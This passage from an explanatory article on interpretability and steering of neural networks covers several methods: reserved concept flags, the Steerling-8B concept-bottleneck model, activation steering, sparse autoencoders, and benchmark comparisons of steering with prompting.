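The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes apart colours whose codes almost coincide. Two codes with a dot product of 0.99 contribute 0.37, but at 0.9 they contribute almost nothing. The third term applies only to examples labelled "red" (ℓ = 1) and pulls their codes towards the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0). A labelled example at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) adds 0.4 times the weight λ_c, and this falls to zero when the example reaches v.

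On average, only 83 of the 96,064 training examples (about 0.09%) had the label. Unlabelled reds ended up near the same direction, probably because an autoencoder tends to give similar colours similar codes.

Since the direction is known, nobody has to search for it afterwards. A user can project it out while the network runs, as in the three-number face, and stop at any time. The user can also delete it permanently by setting to zero the weights that write and read the first number. The table shows how much each edit raised the reconstruction error, which was zero to two decimal places before the edit.

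| Training and edit | Red | Cyan | Five other colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only, projection | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only, deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Reserved dimension, projection | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reserved dimension, deletion | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

We would expect an error of 0.33 if the network replaced red with a random colour. With the anchor alone, deletion also destroyed cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, so its codes probably lay on the negative side of the same axis. Projection left cyan intact, which suggests that in practice it removed only positive values, although the published formula removes both positive and negative ones. To reserve the dimension for red, Fraser and Wielopolski added penalties that push every colour away from it, while the anchor pulls the labelled reds back. With these penalties, deletion affected only red.

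These figures come from models that the researchers chose for their selectivity from 60 training runs. Across all the runs, deletion was less consistent than projection. Deletion may also leave a sign that something is missing, because the code for a red input could be unusually short before the encoder scales it.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to language. Colours have three dimensions and an obvious measure of similarity. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that more complicated concepts may need a larger share of labels. In a transformer, information could also bypass an anchored layer through the residual stream.

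### Reserved flags in a language model

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) work with a much larger network, the 3.8-billion-parameter language model Phi-3-Mini. They reserve 16 of the 3,072 numbers in its residual stream as flags for dogs, cats, animals, food and programming, with one to four numbers per topic. They then fine-tune all the model's weights on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text. Labels record which topics the model needs to know about to write each text, even if the text never names them.

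Training has two stages. In the first, the program writes the correct flag values into the residual stream at every layer, so the model can learn to use the flags before it has to produce them. In the second, the program stops doing this and adds a penalty for wrong flags:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda_t\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{16}\sum_{d}(h_{k,d}-\hat h_{k,d})^2$$

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and K is the number of layers, 32. h is the value of flag d at layer k. Its target, ĥ, is a fixed positive number if the topic is active and zero otherwise. The weight λ_t grows during training. From layer 5 on, the fine-tuned model sets the flags reliably.

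To steer the model, a user overwrites the flags at every layer. Ye and Cui asked for a funny story and got one about an inventor and a parrot. With "animals" and "dogs" forced on, the story was about a dog called Rover. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it was about an owl and a squirrel. Adding "programming" to "animals" and "dogs" produced a story about a dog that learns to code. These examples are striking, but they don't show how often the steering works.

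### Does efficiency make the model depend on the flags?

Ye and Cui expected the model to set the flags correctly but not use them, because it had 3,056 other numbers in which to store a second copy of each topic. They think the steering works because a second copy of "dogs" takes up space that the model could use for something else, so training gradually removes the copy and the model comes to depend on the flag.

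If so, the topics should become harder to read from the other numbers. Ye and Cui tested this by training linear probes at layer 10, using all 3,072 numbers in the original model and the 3,056 unreserved numbers in the fine-tuned model.

| Topic | Original model | Fine-tuned model, without flags |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
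| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell for every flagged topic but hardly changed for finance, so fine-tuning didn't simply make all topics harder to read. But the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, not with one fine-tuned on the same texts without flags. Those texts were built around the five flagged topics, not finance, so fine-tuning on them without flags might also have changed how the model represents those five in particular.

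Much of the information also remains. Assuming that guessing is right half the time, the probes kept about two-thirds of their average advantage over guessing, and they can still detect programming almost as easily as before. This matters little to someone who only wants to steer, provided the model follows the flags, but a data owner who deleted the flags to hide a topic would have hidden very little.

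The dependence also has a simpler explanation. In the first stage, the model receives perfect topic labels that help it predict the text, so ordinary training teaches it to use them whether or not space is scarce. Overwriting the flags later repeats what the program did in that stage. A reliable flag doesn't by itself remove an older copy. In the two-weight network, the correct answer from w₁ stopped w₂ from learning more, but the 0.3 already in w₂ remained. Something else has to reduce it, and competition for space is one candidate.

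The effect of reserving more numbers gives that idea some support. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved numbers, to 12.04 with 64 and to 12.22 with 128. The increase is about 1% for 16 numbers and 11% for 128, which could become a problem in a model with many named concepts, such as Steerling-8B. But perplexity didn't rise in proportion to the space taken. Going from 16 to 64 reserved numbers added 0.88, while the next 64 added only 0.18, so lost space is unlikely to be the only cause.

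## Can a whole language model be built around named concepts?

Ye and Cui gave five topics a fixed place in another company's pretrained language model. Guide Labs, an AI company, instead trained a model from scratch with 33,732 named concepts placed just before the output. It announced the model in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), and Madsen and colleagues later described it in a technical report. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

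Earlier designs were much smaller. *Backpack Language Models* (2023) gives each word several "sense vectors" and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but its senses have no names until someone inspects them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025) uses named concepts, which ChatGPT generated for specific tasks such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Its accuracy on these tasks was close to that of ordinary classifiers. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, most weights are zero, so a person can trace the few connections behind a simple behaviour. However, the sparser models were less capable, and their connections have no labels.

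### Where the concepts come from

A concept bottleneck needs examples labelled with concepts, and nobody had labelled a trillion tokens of text this way. Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas to label them in three stages.

First, they split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. They then had a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, attach 10 to 15 free-form tags to each passage. A passage about a Pokémon game received tags such as "gaming", "random-generation" and "informational-guide". This produced about 14 million different tags.

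Next, they grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. They discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags had too little in common, used Mistral to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.

Finally, they trained a smaller network to recognise the concepts and ran it on about 11 billion passages. The network's 33,732 labels consist of roughly 33,606 topics, 80 tones, 38 references to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. The topics reflect the training text, so 38% of the library is science and 8% is medicine.

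The labels are noisy. Mistral rated how well they fitted passages held back from training, and the average was 2.94 on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present.

The concept names did better in a small study with people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent or noisy. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. These ratings covered only 0.1% of the library, and they tested whether a name fits a list of words, but not whether Steerling-8B uses the concept as the name suggests.

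### A score made of concepts

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion language model*. During training, it learns to fill in hidden tokens in a text. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in step by step, beginning with the one it predicts most confidently.

For each hidden token, the transformer produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling-8B has a *concept module* in between, which divides the vector into three parts:

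$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts, each of which has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector Kᵢ. The second part, û, has the same form but comes from 101,196 other concepts that the model learns without labels. The third part, the *residual* ε, is whatever the first two leave out.

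The technical report mentions 33,000 concepts in some places and over 100,000 in others because only the larger figure includes unnamed concepts.

The output layer is linear, so the score for a token y is also a sum of three parts:

$$\ell_y = \hat k\cdot W_y + \hat u\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where W_y is the output layer's vector for y. Suppose the model is filling in the last word of "after the match, the crowd left the ...", and only two words are possible. The concept "football" has an activation of 0.9, and "live events" has 0.5.

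| Part of the score | "stadium" | "theatre" |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
| Live events | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The probability of "stadium" is e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%. If a user sets "football" to 0 and leaves the other parts alone, the score for "stadium" falls to 2.3, the score for "theatre" rises to 3.9, and the probability of "stadium" drops to 17%.

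The rise in "theatre" is a side effect, because the user only wanted less football. In a real case, subtracting a concept about academic publishing promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract a concept's contribution only from tokens the concept favours. With that rule, "theatre" stays at 3.0 and "stadium" has a probability of 33%. To suppress a concept fully, they also push the transformer's earlier layers away from it.

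Steerling-8B has almost 135,000 concept vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so it can't reserve separate numbers for each concept, as Ye and Cui did for each topic. At most 4,096 of the vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so moving h along one concept's direction will often also move it along others.

### Training the concept module

Training combines four losses. The ordinary language modelling loss rewards correct predictions of the hidden tokens.

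The *concept loss* compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't specify which words express the concept, so the program combines the activations of the passage's hidden tokens:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1-k_{c,t})$$

If three tokens activate "football" at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined value is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93, so one strong activation is enough to match the label.

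The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed concepts to supply the part of h that the correctly labelled concepts miss, which should make the residual small. Training also randomly deletes some of the residual, 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage the model from relying on it.

The *independence loss* discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. It is the sum of the squared covariances between the numbers in k̂ and those in û, up to a scaling factor. Unlike the perpendicularity penalty in earlier concept bottleneck generative models, it penalizes a copy such as k̂ = (a, 0) and û = (0, a), because the covariance of a with itself is not zero when a varies. But it can fail to penalize a nonlinear copy, such as a² when a is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1.

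A training schedule is meant to limit leakage in the concept scores. At the start, the output layer receives k̂ computed from the correct labels. The model's own activations gradually replace these values, initially half the time and always by the end of a later training stage. In a smaller test model, switching entirely to the model's own activations too early didn't reduce general ability, but the concepts matched their names much less well. Their score on the 1-to-5 alignment measure described below leveled off near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7.

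### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable* if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

1. *Nativeness:* the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement:* the explanation predicts how much an edit will change the output, within a stated error.
3. *Validity:* training has prepared the model for the edits that the explanation relies on.
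4. *Interpretation:* each variable's description is accurate.
5. *Coverage:* the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

One reason for choosing a diffusion model is that it allows a valid test of how much an input word matters. A user can replace the word with the marker for a hidden token, which the model has seen throughout training. Most ordinary language models have no comparable way to represent a missing word.

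The sum in the football example exactly predicts the effects of edits made in the concept module, so it satisfies the second condition for those edits. It can't show that the fourth condition is met. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. The sum correctly predicts the effect of changing this variable, but the change also affects gender, which a user couldn't tell from the name.

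The exactness is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the residual guarantees it. Suppose the concept module had missed football and given it an activation of 0 from the start. The residual for "stadium" would then be 3.2 instead of 0.5, and the total would still be 5. Madsen and colleagues note in one of their experiments that, with the residual included, the three parts always add up to the original h. They would still add up if someone shuffled all the concept names or replaced the concept vectors with random ones.

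An edit therefore changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual after the edit would cancel the change. An early forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* raised a related worry, that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even though the concepts don't drive its decisions. How well the explanation works depends on how much of the score the residual supplies and whether the concepts match their names, and these need to be measured separately.

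### How much of a prediction passes through the concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure the first with *concept contribution*:

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

For "stadium" in the example, this is (3.7 + 0.8)/5 = 90%. Steerling-8B averaged 85.1% after its main training, 87.6% after a second stage called *mid-training*, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

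These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, and the share for named concepts alone could be much lower. If the named concepts contributed 0.5 to "stadium" and the unnamed ones 4.0, the concept contribution would still be 90%. Using absolute values can also understate the residual's importance. If the named part adds 10, the unnamed part subtracts 9.5 and the residual adds 0.5, the concept contribution is 97.5%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 1.

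Removing the residual would force everything through the concepts, but it lowers accuracy. Madsen and colleagues tried this with models of about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, accuracy levelled off at around 31% without the residual and 36% with it, compared with 25% for guessing. More than 100,000 unnamed concepts couldn't make up for what the named ones missed, so incomplete concept lists still reduce accuracy even in a very large bottleneck.

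They use *known concept alignment* to measure how well a concept's vector matches its name. For a sample of concepts, Mistral sees the tokens that each vector promotes most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they represent the name. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 after mid-training, between "partially" and "mostly". This test could catch a vector labelled "football" that promotes cooking words, but it is less suited to detecting leakage, because a vector could promote the right words while its activation also depends on something the name doesn't cover. Mistral also wrote the concept names, so the judge isn't independent of the concept library.

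The concept loss is meant to measure how well Steerling-8B detects concepts in new text, but its rounded value of 0.002 is little evidence of that because nearly every concept is absent from any given passage. The labelling network assigned about eight concepts per passage on held-out text. If that is typical, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would score about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002.

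### Does the cost grow with the size of the model?

Madsen and colleagues compared ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion language models like Steerling-8B, training each kind with and without a concept module. For each kind, they trained several model sizes at each of four compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss at each budget. They then fitted a power law, L = aC^α, where L is that lowest loss and C is the amount of computation.

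| Model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in loss with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept module worsens performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. They don't claim that models with concepts would eventually overtake the others, though the fits, taken literally, suggest this. They attribute the steeper slope for models with concepts to the smallest models, where the concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters and puts them at a disadvantage. In Steerling-8B, its share is about 4%.

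The comparison gives no sign that the penalty grows with size, but it can't show precisely how large the penalty is for larger models. Each slope rests on only four points. The technical report describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the largest budget listed for models with concepts is only about 31 times the smallest. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as that largest budget. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted by a fit to the smaller models, but without an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, this result doesn't show how much the concepts increased the loss.

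The interpretability measures also improved with more computation in both kinds of model. Known concept alignment depended mainly on the amount of training text, while the concept and independence losses depended more on model size. Forecasts from the smaller models were close to the actual values for concept contribution (91.5% forecast, 87.6% actual) and alignment (3.87 forecast, 3.77 actual).

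The independence loss was 1.55, which is better or worse than expected depending on the forecast. A fit based on computation alone predicted 2.16, so the loss looked better than expected, and the report's summary presents it that way. A second fit, which treats model size and amount of text separately and matches the small models better, predicted 0.62. Compared with this second forecast, the named and unnamed concepts overlap much more than expected.

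The loss was low for most of the main run, rose sharply in the last third, fell during mid-training and reached 2.86 after instruction training, its highest value at the end of any stage. Madsen and colleagues think the loss rose in the main run because the model had to rely more on its own activations just as the program was hiding most of the text. There was no sign of this rise in the smaller test runs.

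### Benchmark results

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The main run took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors, which is very small by the standards of current leading models. Madsen and colleagues compared the model with six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The averages for the base models cover seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The averages for the instruction-trained versions cover six tests, only some of which are the same.

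| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The base model's average is about 11% below that of its peers, which supports the claim that it is competitive for the computation it used. However, it is nearly 16 points behind the best of them, and all six date from 2023 to 2025. After instruction training, its average is 26% below that of the five peers listed.

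The models also differ in their training text, design and amount of computation, so these gaps don't measure how much interpretability reduces performance. Steerling-8B's main training run hid too much of the text towards the end and included little mathematics or code. Mid-training corrected much of this, raising accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. An ordinary model trained on the same text with the same mistakes would have been a better comparison.

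### How well does steering work?

Steerling-8B has a learned vector for every named concept, so a user doesn't have to estimate one from examples. To strengthen a concept, the program adds a multiple of its vector to h at the hidden tokens, in a chosen layer and every later one. The multiple varies by concept so that the largest effect on any token's score is about the same for every concept.

The exact sum no longer predicts the full effect of such an edit, because later layers process the added vector before it reaches the concept module. This means the edit that Madsen and colleagues tested is not the one the sum explains.

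They chose 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Mistral rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency and coherence. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
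|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but the text was much less fluent. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, whatever the steering strength. Madsen and colleagues think this happened because the model was not trained with added concept vectors.

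They therefore included four short steering phases in mid-training, using text in which each token had its own concept labels. They added a concept's vector at the tokens labelled with it. One new loss trained the model to activate the concept, and another trained it to give more probability to words typical of the concept.

To isolate the effect of the steering phases, they ran a shorter mid-training stage with and without them. Adding the phases raised the steered model's concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and its quality score from 0.989 to 1.139. The phases thus mainly made the text more fluent, while most of the gain in expressing concepts came from ordinary mid-training. Results on general benchmarks barely changed.

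After the full mid-training stage, steering scored 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 that the earlier model scored with an ordinary prompt. The published comparison includes no prompt score for the mid-trained model, and that score might have improved too. On this evidence, a user who just wants text about football has little reason to prefer steering to prompting. Steering might be more useful when a user wants to reduce a concept or can't rely on the model to follow a prompt, but this test covered neither case.

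The averages don't measure how often steering succeeds. If half the continuations scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, although every continuation would have failed. Madsen and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean for each continuation separately and averaged the results. This score also rose, from 0.843 after main training to 0.963 after mid-training, but it was still less than half the maximum of 2.

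Guide Labs ran all these tests on its own model, with Mistral as the judge. It released code for running the model but not for training it, which makes the scaling study hard for others to repeat. Others can still test the finished model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) did so on clinical cases, with less encouraging results for correcting errors.

### Concepts that the library leaves out

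The developers fixed the library before training, and most of its entries are topics. A user can look for "football", but a concept that Atlas missed has no label. Adding a label to the library later wouldn't by itself teach the model to recognise the concept. Madsen and colleagues describe these choices as a first version and expect later libraries to grow and let users add concepts.

The unnamed concepts cover some of what the named ones miss. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of recognisable concepts that were not labelled in training. One responds to British spelling, another to the word "you" in six languages, and others to typing errors or broken characters. The steering method works on these too, since each has its own vector. But a user first has to find the right one among 101,196 and work out what it represents, much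 as with a model that wasn't built for control.

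## Can a model that was not built for control be steered anyway?

Most language models have no reserved flags and no layer of named concepts. To control one from the inside, a user has to find out how the trained model represents a concept and change that representation while the model runs. The simplest method applies the edit Shen and colleagues used on faces, h + αv, to the model's residual stream.

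### Adding a direction while the model runs

*Activation steering* can find its direction by subtracting averages, as in the three-number face. The user records the vectors at one layer for texts with a concept and texts without it, and the difference between the two averages is the *steering vector* v. When the model generates text, the program adds αv to the vectors at that layer, where α sets the strength. In 2023, Turner and colleagues described steering language models with added vectors, and Zou and colleagues gave the name *representation engineering* to the wider practice of reading and editing a model's representations.

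Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each text. Two texts about football give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two about other subjects give (0, 3) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so v = (3, 0). The second number varies within each group but has the same average in both, so it cancels in the subtraction.

The model now continues "After lunch we walked to the ..." from h = (0, 2), and only three words are possible. Their scores are 2h₂ for "station", h₁ + 2h₂ − 2 for "stadium" and 2h₁ − 4 for "scored". The second number, h₂, represents how strongly the grammar favors a noun, so it doesn't raise the score of "scored", a verb.

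| α | Vector | "station" | "stadium" | "scored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | (3, 2) | 26% | 71% | 4% |
| 3 | (9, 2) | 0% | 5% | 95% |

With α = 1, the sentence turns to football and probably stays grammatical. With α = 3, it becomes "we walked to the scored", because the football number outweighs the grammar. The vector (9, 2) is also far from the examples, where the first number never exceeded 5, and a real model's later layers may respond unpredictably to such inputs.

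*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and groups the many steering methods by how they find a concept. Some compare the model's activations on chosen inputs, as in the football example. Others search for a change in the activations that makes desired outputs more likely, such as answers that people preferred. A third group learns features from unlabelled text, then looks for the one that matches the concept.

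A developer can also build the edit into the weights. In one example, the developer takes activations for prompts that tell the model to be honest, subtracts activations for prompts that tell it to lie, and trains a small set of extra weights to push activations in the resulting direction. Wehner and colleagues note that steering can work with few examples, adds almost no computation and is easy to switch off. They say it still needs to become more reliable, work better with several concepts, long texts and unfamiliar inputs, and do less damage to the model's general ability.

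### Finding directions without choosing concepts first

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, looks for directions without a list of concepts. Its training data are vectors x recorded from a finished model. The encoder turns each one into a much longer list z in which nearly every number is zero, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

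The function σ sets low values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The second term grows with the sizes of the numbers in z, which discourages the encoder from using many at once. Each number in z is the activation of a *feature*, and each feature has its own direction in the decoder. For a model with 2,304 numbers per token, a typical SAE might have 73,728 features. Another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description of it, so a user can find features by searching the descriptions for a word such as "football".

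To steer, the user can add a feature's decoder direction, or set the feature's activation to a chosen value and decode. Since x̂ never matches x exactly, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) computes the error x − x̂ before the edit and adds it back afterward. The residual in Steerling-8B works much the same way.

Locatello and colleagues showed that unlabelled data can't identify the true factors without further assumptions. An SAE assumes that only a few features are active at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this assumption is enough to recover the true features. They built artificial vectors, each 100 numbers long, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the vectors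 but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which strictly limits how many features can be active, recovered 43%.

The correct features of a real model aren't known, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose parts had to stay random or nearly so. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Versions with completely fixed random directions did worse, scoring about 0.6 on the editing test.

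Learned directions may still be better than random ones. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that point, so training can still change it considerably. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. The editing test is also weak evidence about how well individual features work as controls, because it trains a mask that can swap any combination of features.

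### Steering compared with prompting

A user who wants text about football can also ask for it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer taken from descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, the methods that needed training data got 144 short texts, half of them containing the concept.

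The steered models then answered ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues used half the instructions to pick the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, and the other half to measure performance at that strength. They also used AUROC to measure how well each method detected the concept in new text.

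| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit of the representation) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights, smaller model only | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
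| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best, and its lead was wider on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. The difference in means, the method from the football example, scored at most 0.32 at any layer. Raising the strength always made the models worse at following instructions. At the earlier layers, raising it too far also lowered the concept score.

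The comparison puts steering at a disadvantage in some ways. Developers train these models to follow prompts, and Wu and colleagues think the SAEs scored poorly partly because their descriptions often concern particular words rather than broader ideas. The steering test also covers only adding a concept to an answer, so it doesn't show which method is better at suppressing one.

Wehner and colleagues reviewed the literature and reached a different conclusion: steering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. But the papers they reviewed differ in their concepts, models and measures, and a paper that introduces a steering method may be more likely to report a comparison in which that method does better. AxBench is stronger evidence for the requests it covers because it applies the methods to the same concepts and instructions.

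### Why a good detector can be a poor control

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Similarly, using labelled texts to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

For example, suppose that football adds 3 to the first of two numbers, and that both numbers contain the same random amount n. A text about football then has the vector (3 + n, n), and any other text has (n, n). A probe with the direction (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first. This cancels n and leaves 3 for football and 0 for anything else, so the probe is always right. But the model represents football along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which football does not affect. The difference in means between the two kinds of text is (3, 0), which points in the same direction the model uses.

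Even that direction may not affect the output. For example, BERT's representations encoded where phrases start, but removing this information didn't harm its word predictions. A description based on the texts that activate a feature therefore can't establish how changing the feature will affect the output.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the interpretability and steerability of 65,536 sparse autoencoder features in CLIP's image encoder. This encoder supplies the visual input to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. An automatic tool matched each feature to a concept, and the interpretability score was how closely the two matched. To measure steerability, the researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image, set one feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The steerability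 score was how close in meaning that word was to the feature's concept.

| | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Above-average interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most features are weak in interpretability, steerability or both. This is partly because they used the average as the dividing line, and many features will fall below the average however good they all are. The weak relationship between the two measures is more informative. About 49% of the more interpretable features had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the others, so having a clear description does little to predict whether a feature can steer the model.

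The SAE also lacked 27% and 45% of the concepts on two lists related to its training images. The researchers therefore deleted the weakest features, kept about 30,000, and added a small concept bottleneck for user-listed concepts that the remaining features didn't cover. Across three systems, average interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%.

The better steering came from deleting weak features, not from the bottleneck itself. In one of the LLaVA tests, the deletion raised average steerability from 0.198 to 0.263 without improving any feature. The bottleneck then added missing concepts with clearer meanings. These averaged 0.231, which was better than the original features but low enough to bring the overall average down slightly, to 0.261.

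### Methods that narrowed the gap

AxBench included a new method from Wu and colleagues, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction w for each concept and leaves the model's weights alone. The same direction has to detect the concept and steer towards it. During training, the program computes a detection score h·w for every token, setting negative scores to zero, and replaces each vector by

$$h + m\,w$$

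where m is the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. It then adjusts w so that the edited model gives more probability to texts containing the concept. A difference in means depends only on where the representations lie, whereas this training also takes account of what the edit does to the output. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high with the same examples. On the smaller model it came close to prompting at one layer, with 0.633 against 0.698, but on the larger model it was far behind.

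Jørgensen and Hansen kept ordinary SAE features but improved how they are chosen and named. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active in many of the posts with that tag and few of the others. They dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum among tags with enough posts.

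On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting was still better, but the gap had mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so much of the remaining overall gap must have come from answers that were less fluent or followed the instruction less well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

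The new scores aren't directly comparable with LoRA's, because LoRA was tested on the original concepts and the new scores come from popular topics with simple names. Prompting also did better on the new topics. The result shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well and that labelled data can help find them, but not that a typical feature works this well. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose α separately for each feature and say that Wu and colleagues used one value for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for every concept, so this difference may not explain the improvement.

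### When a straight line is the wrong path

All these methods move a representation in a straight line. This suits a concept that only gets stronger or weaker, but the days of the week don't vary that way. When the language model Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", its representations of the seven answers form a rough circle in calendar order. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a 2026 article from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, explains that steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the circle.

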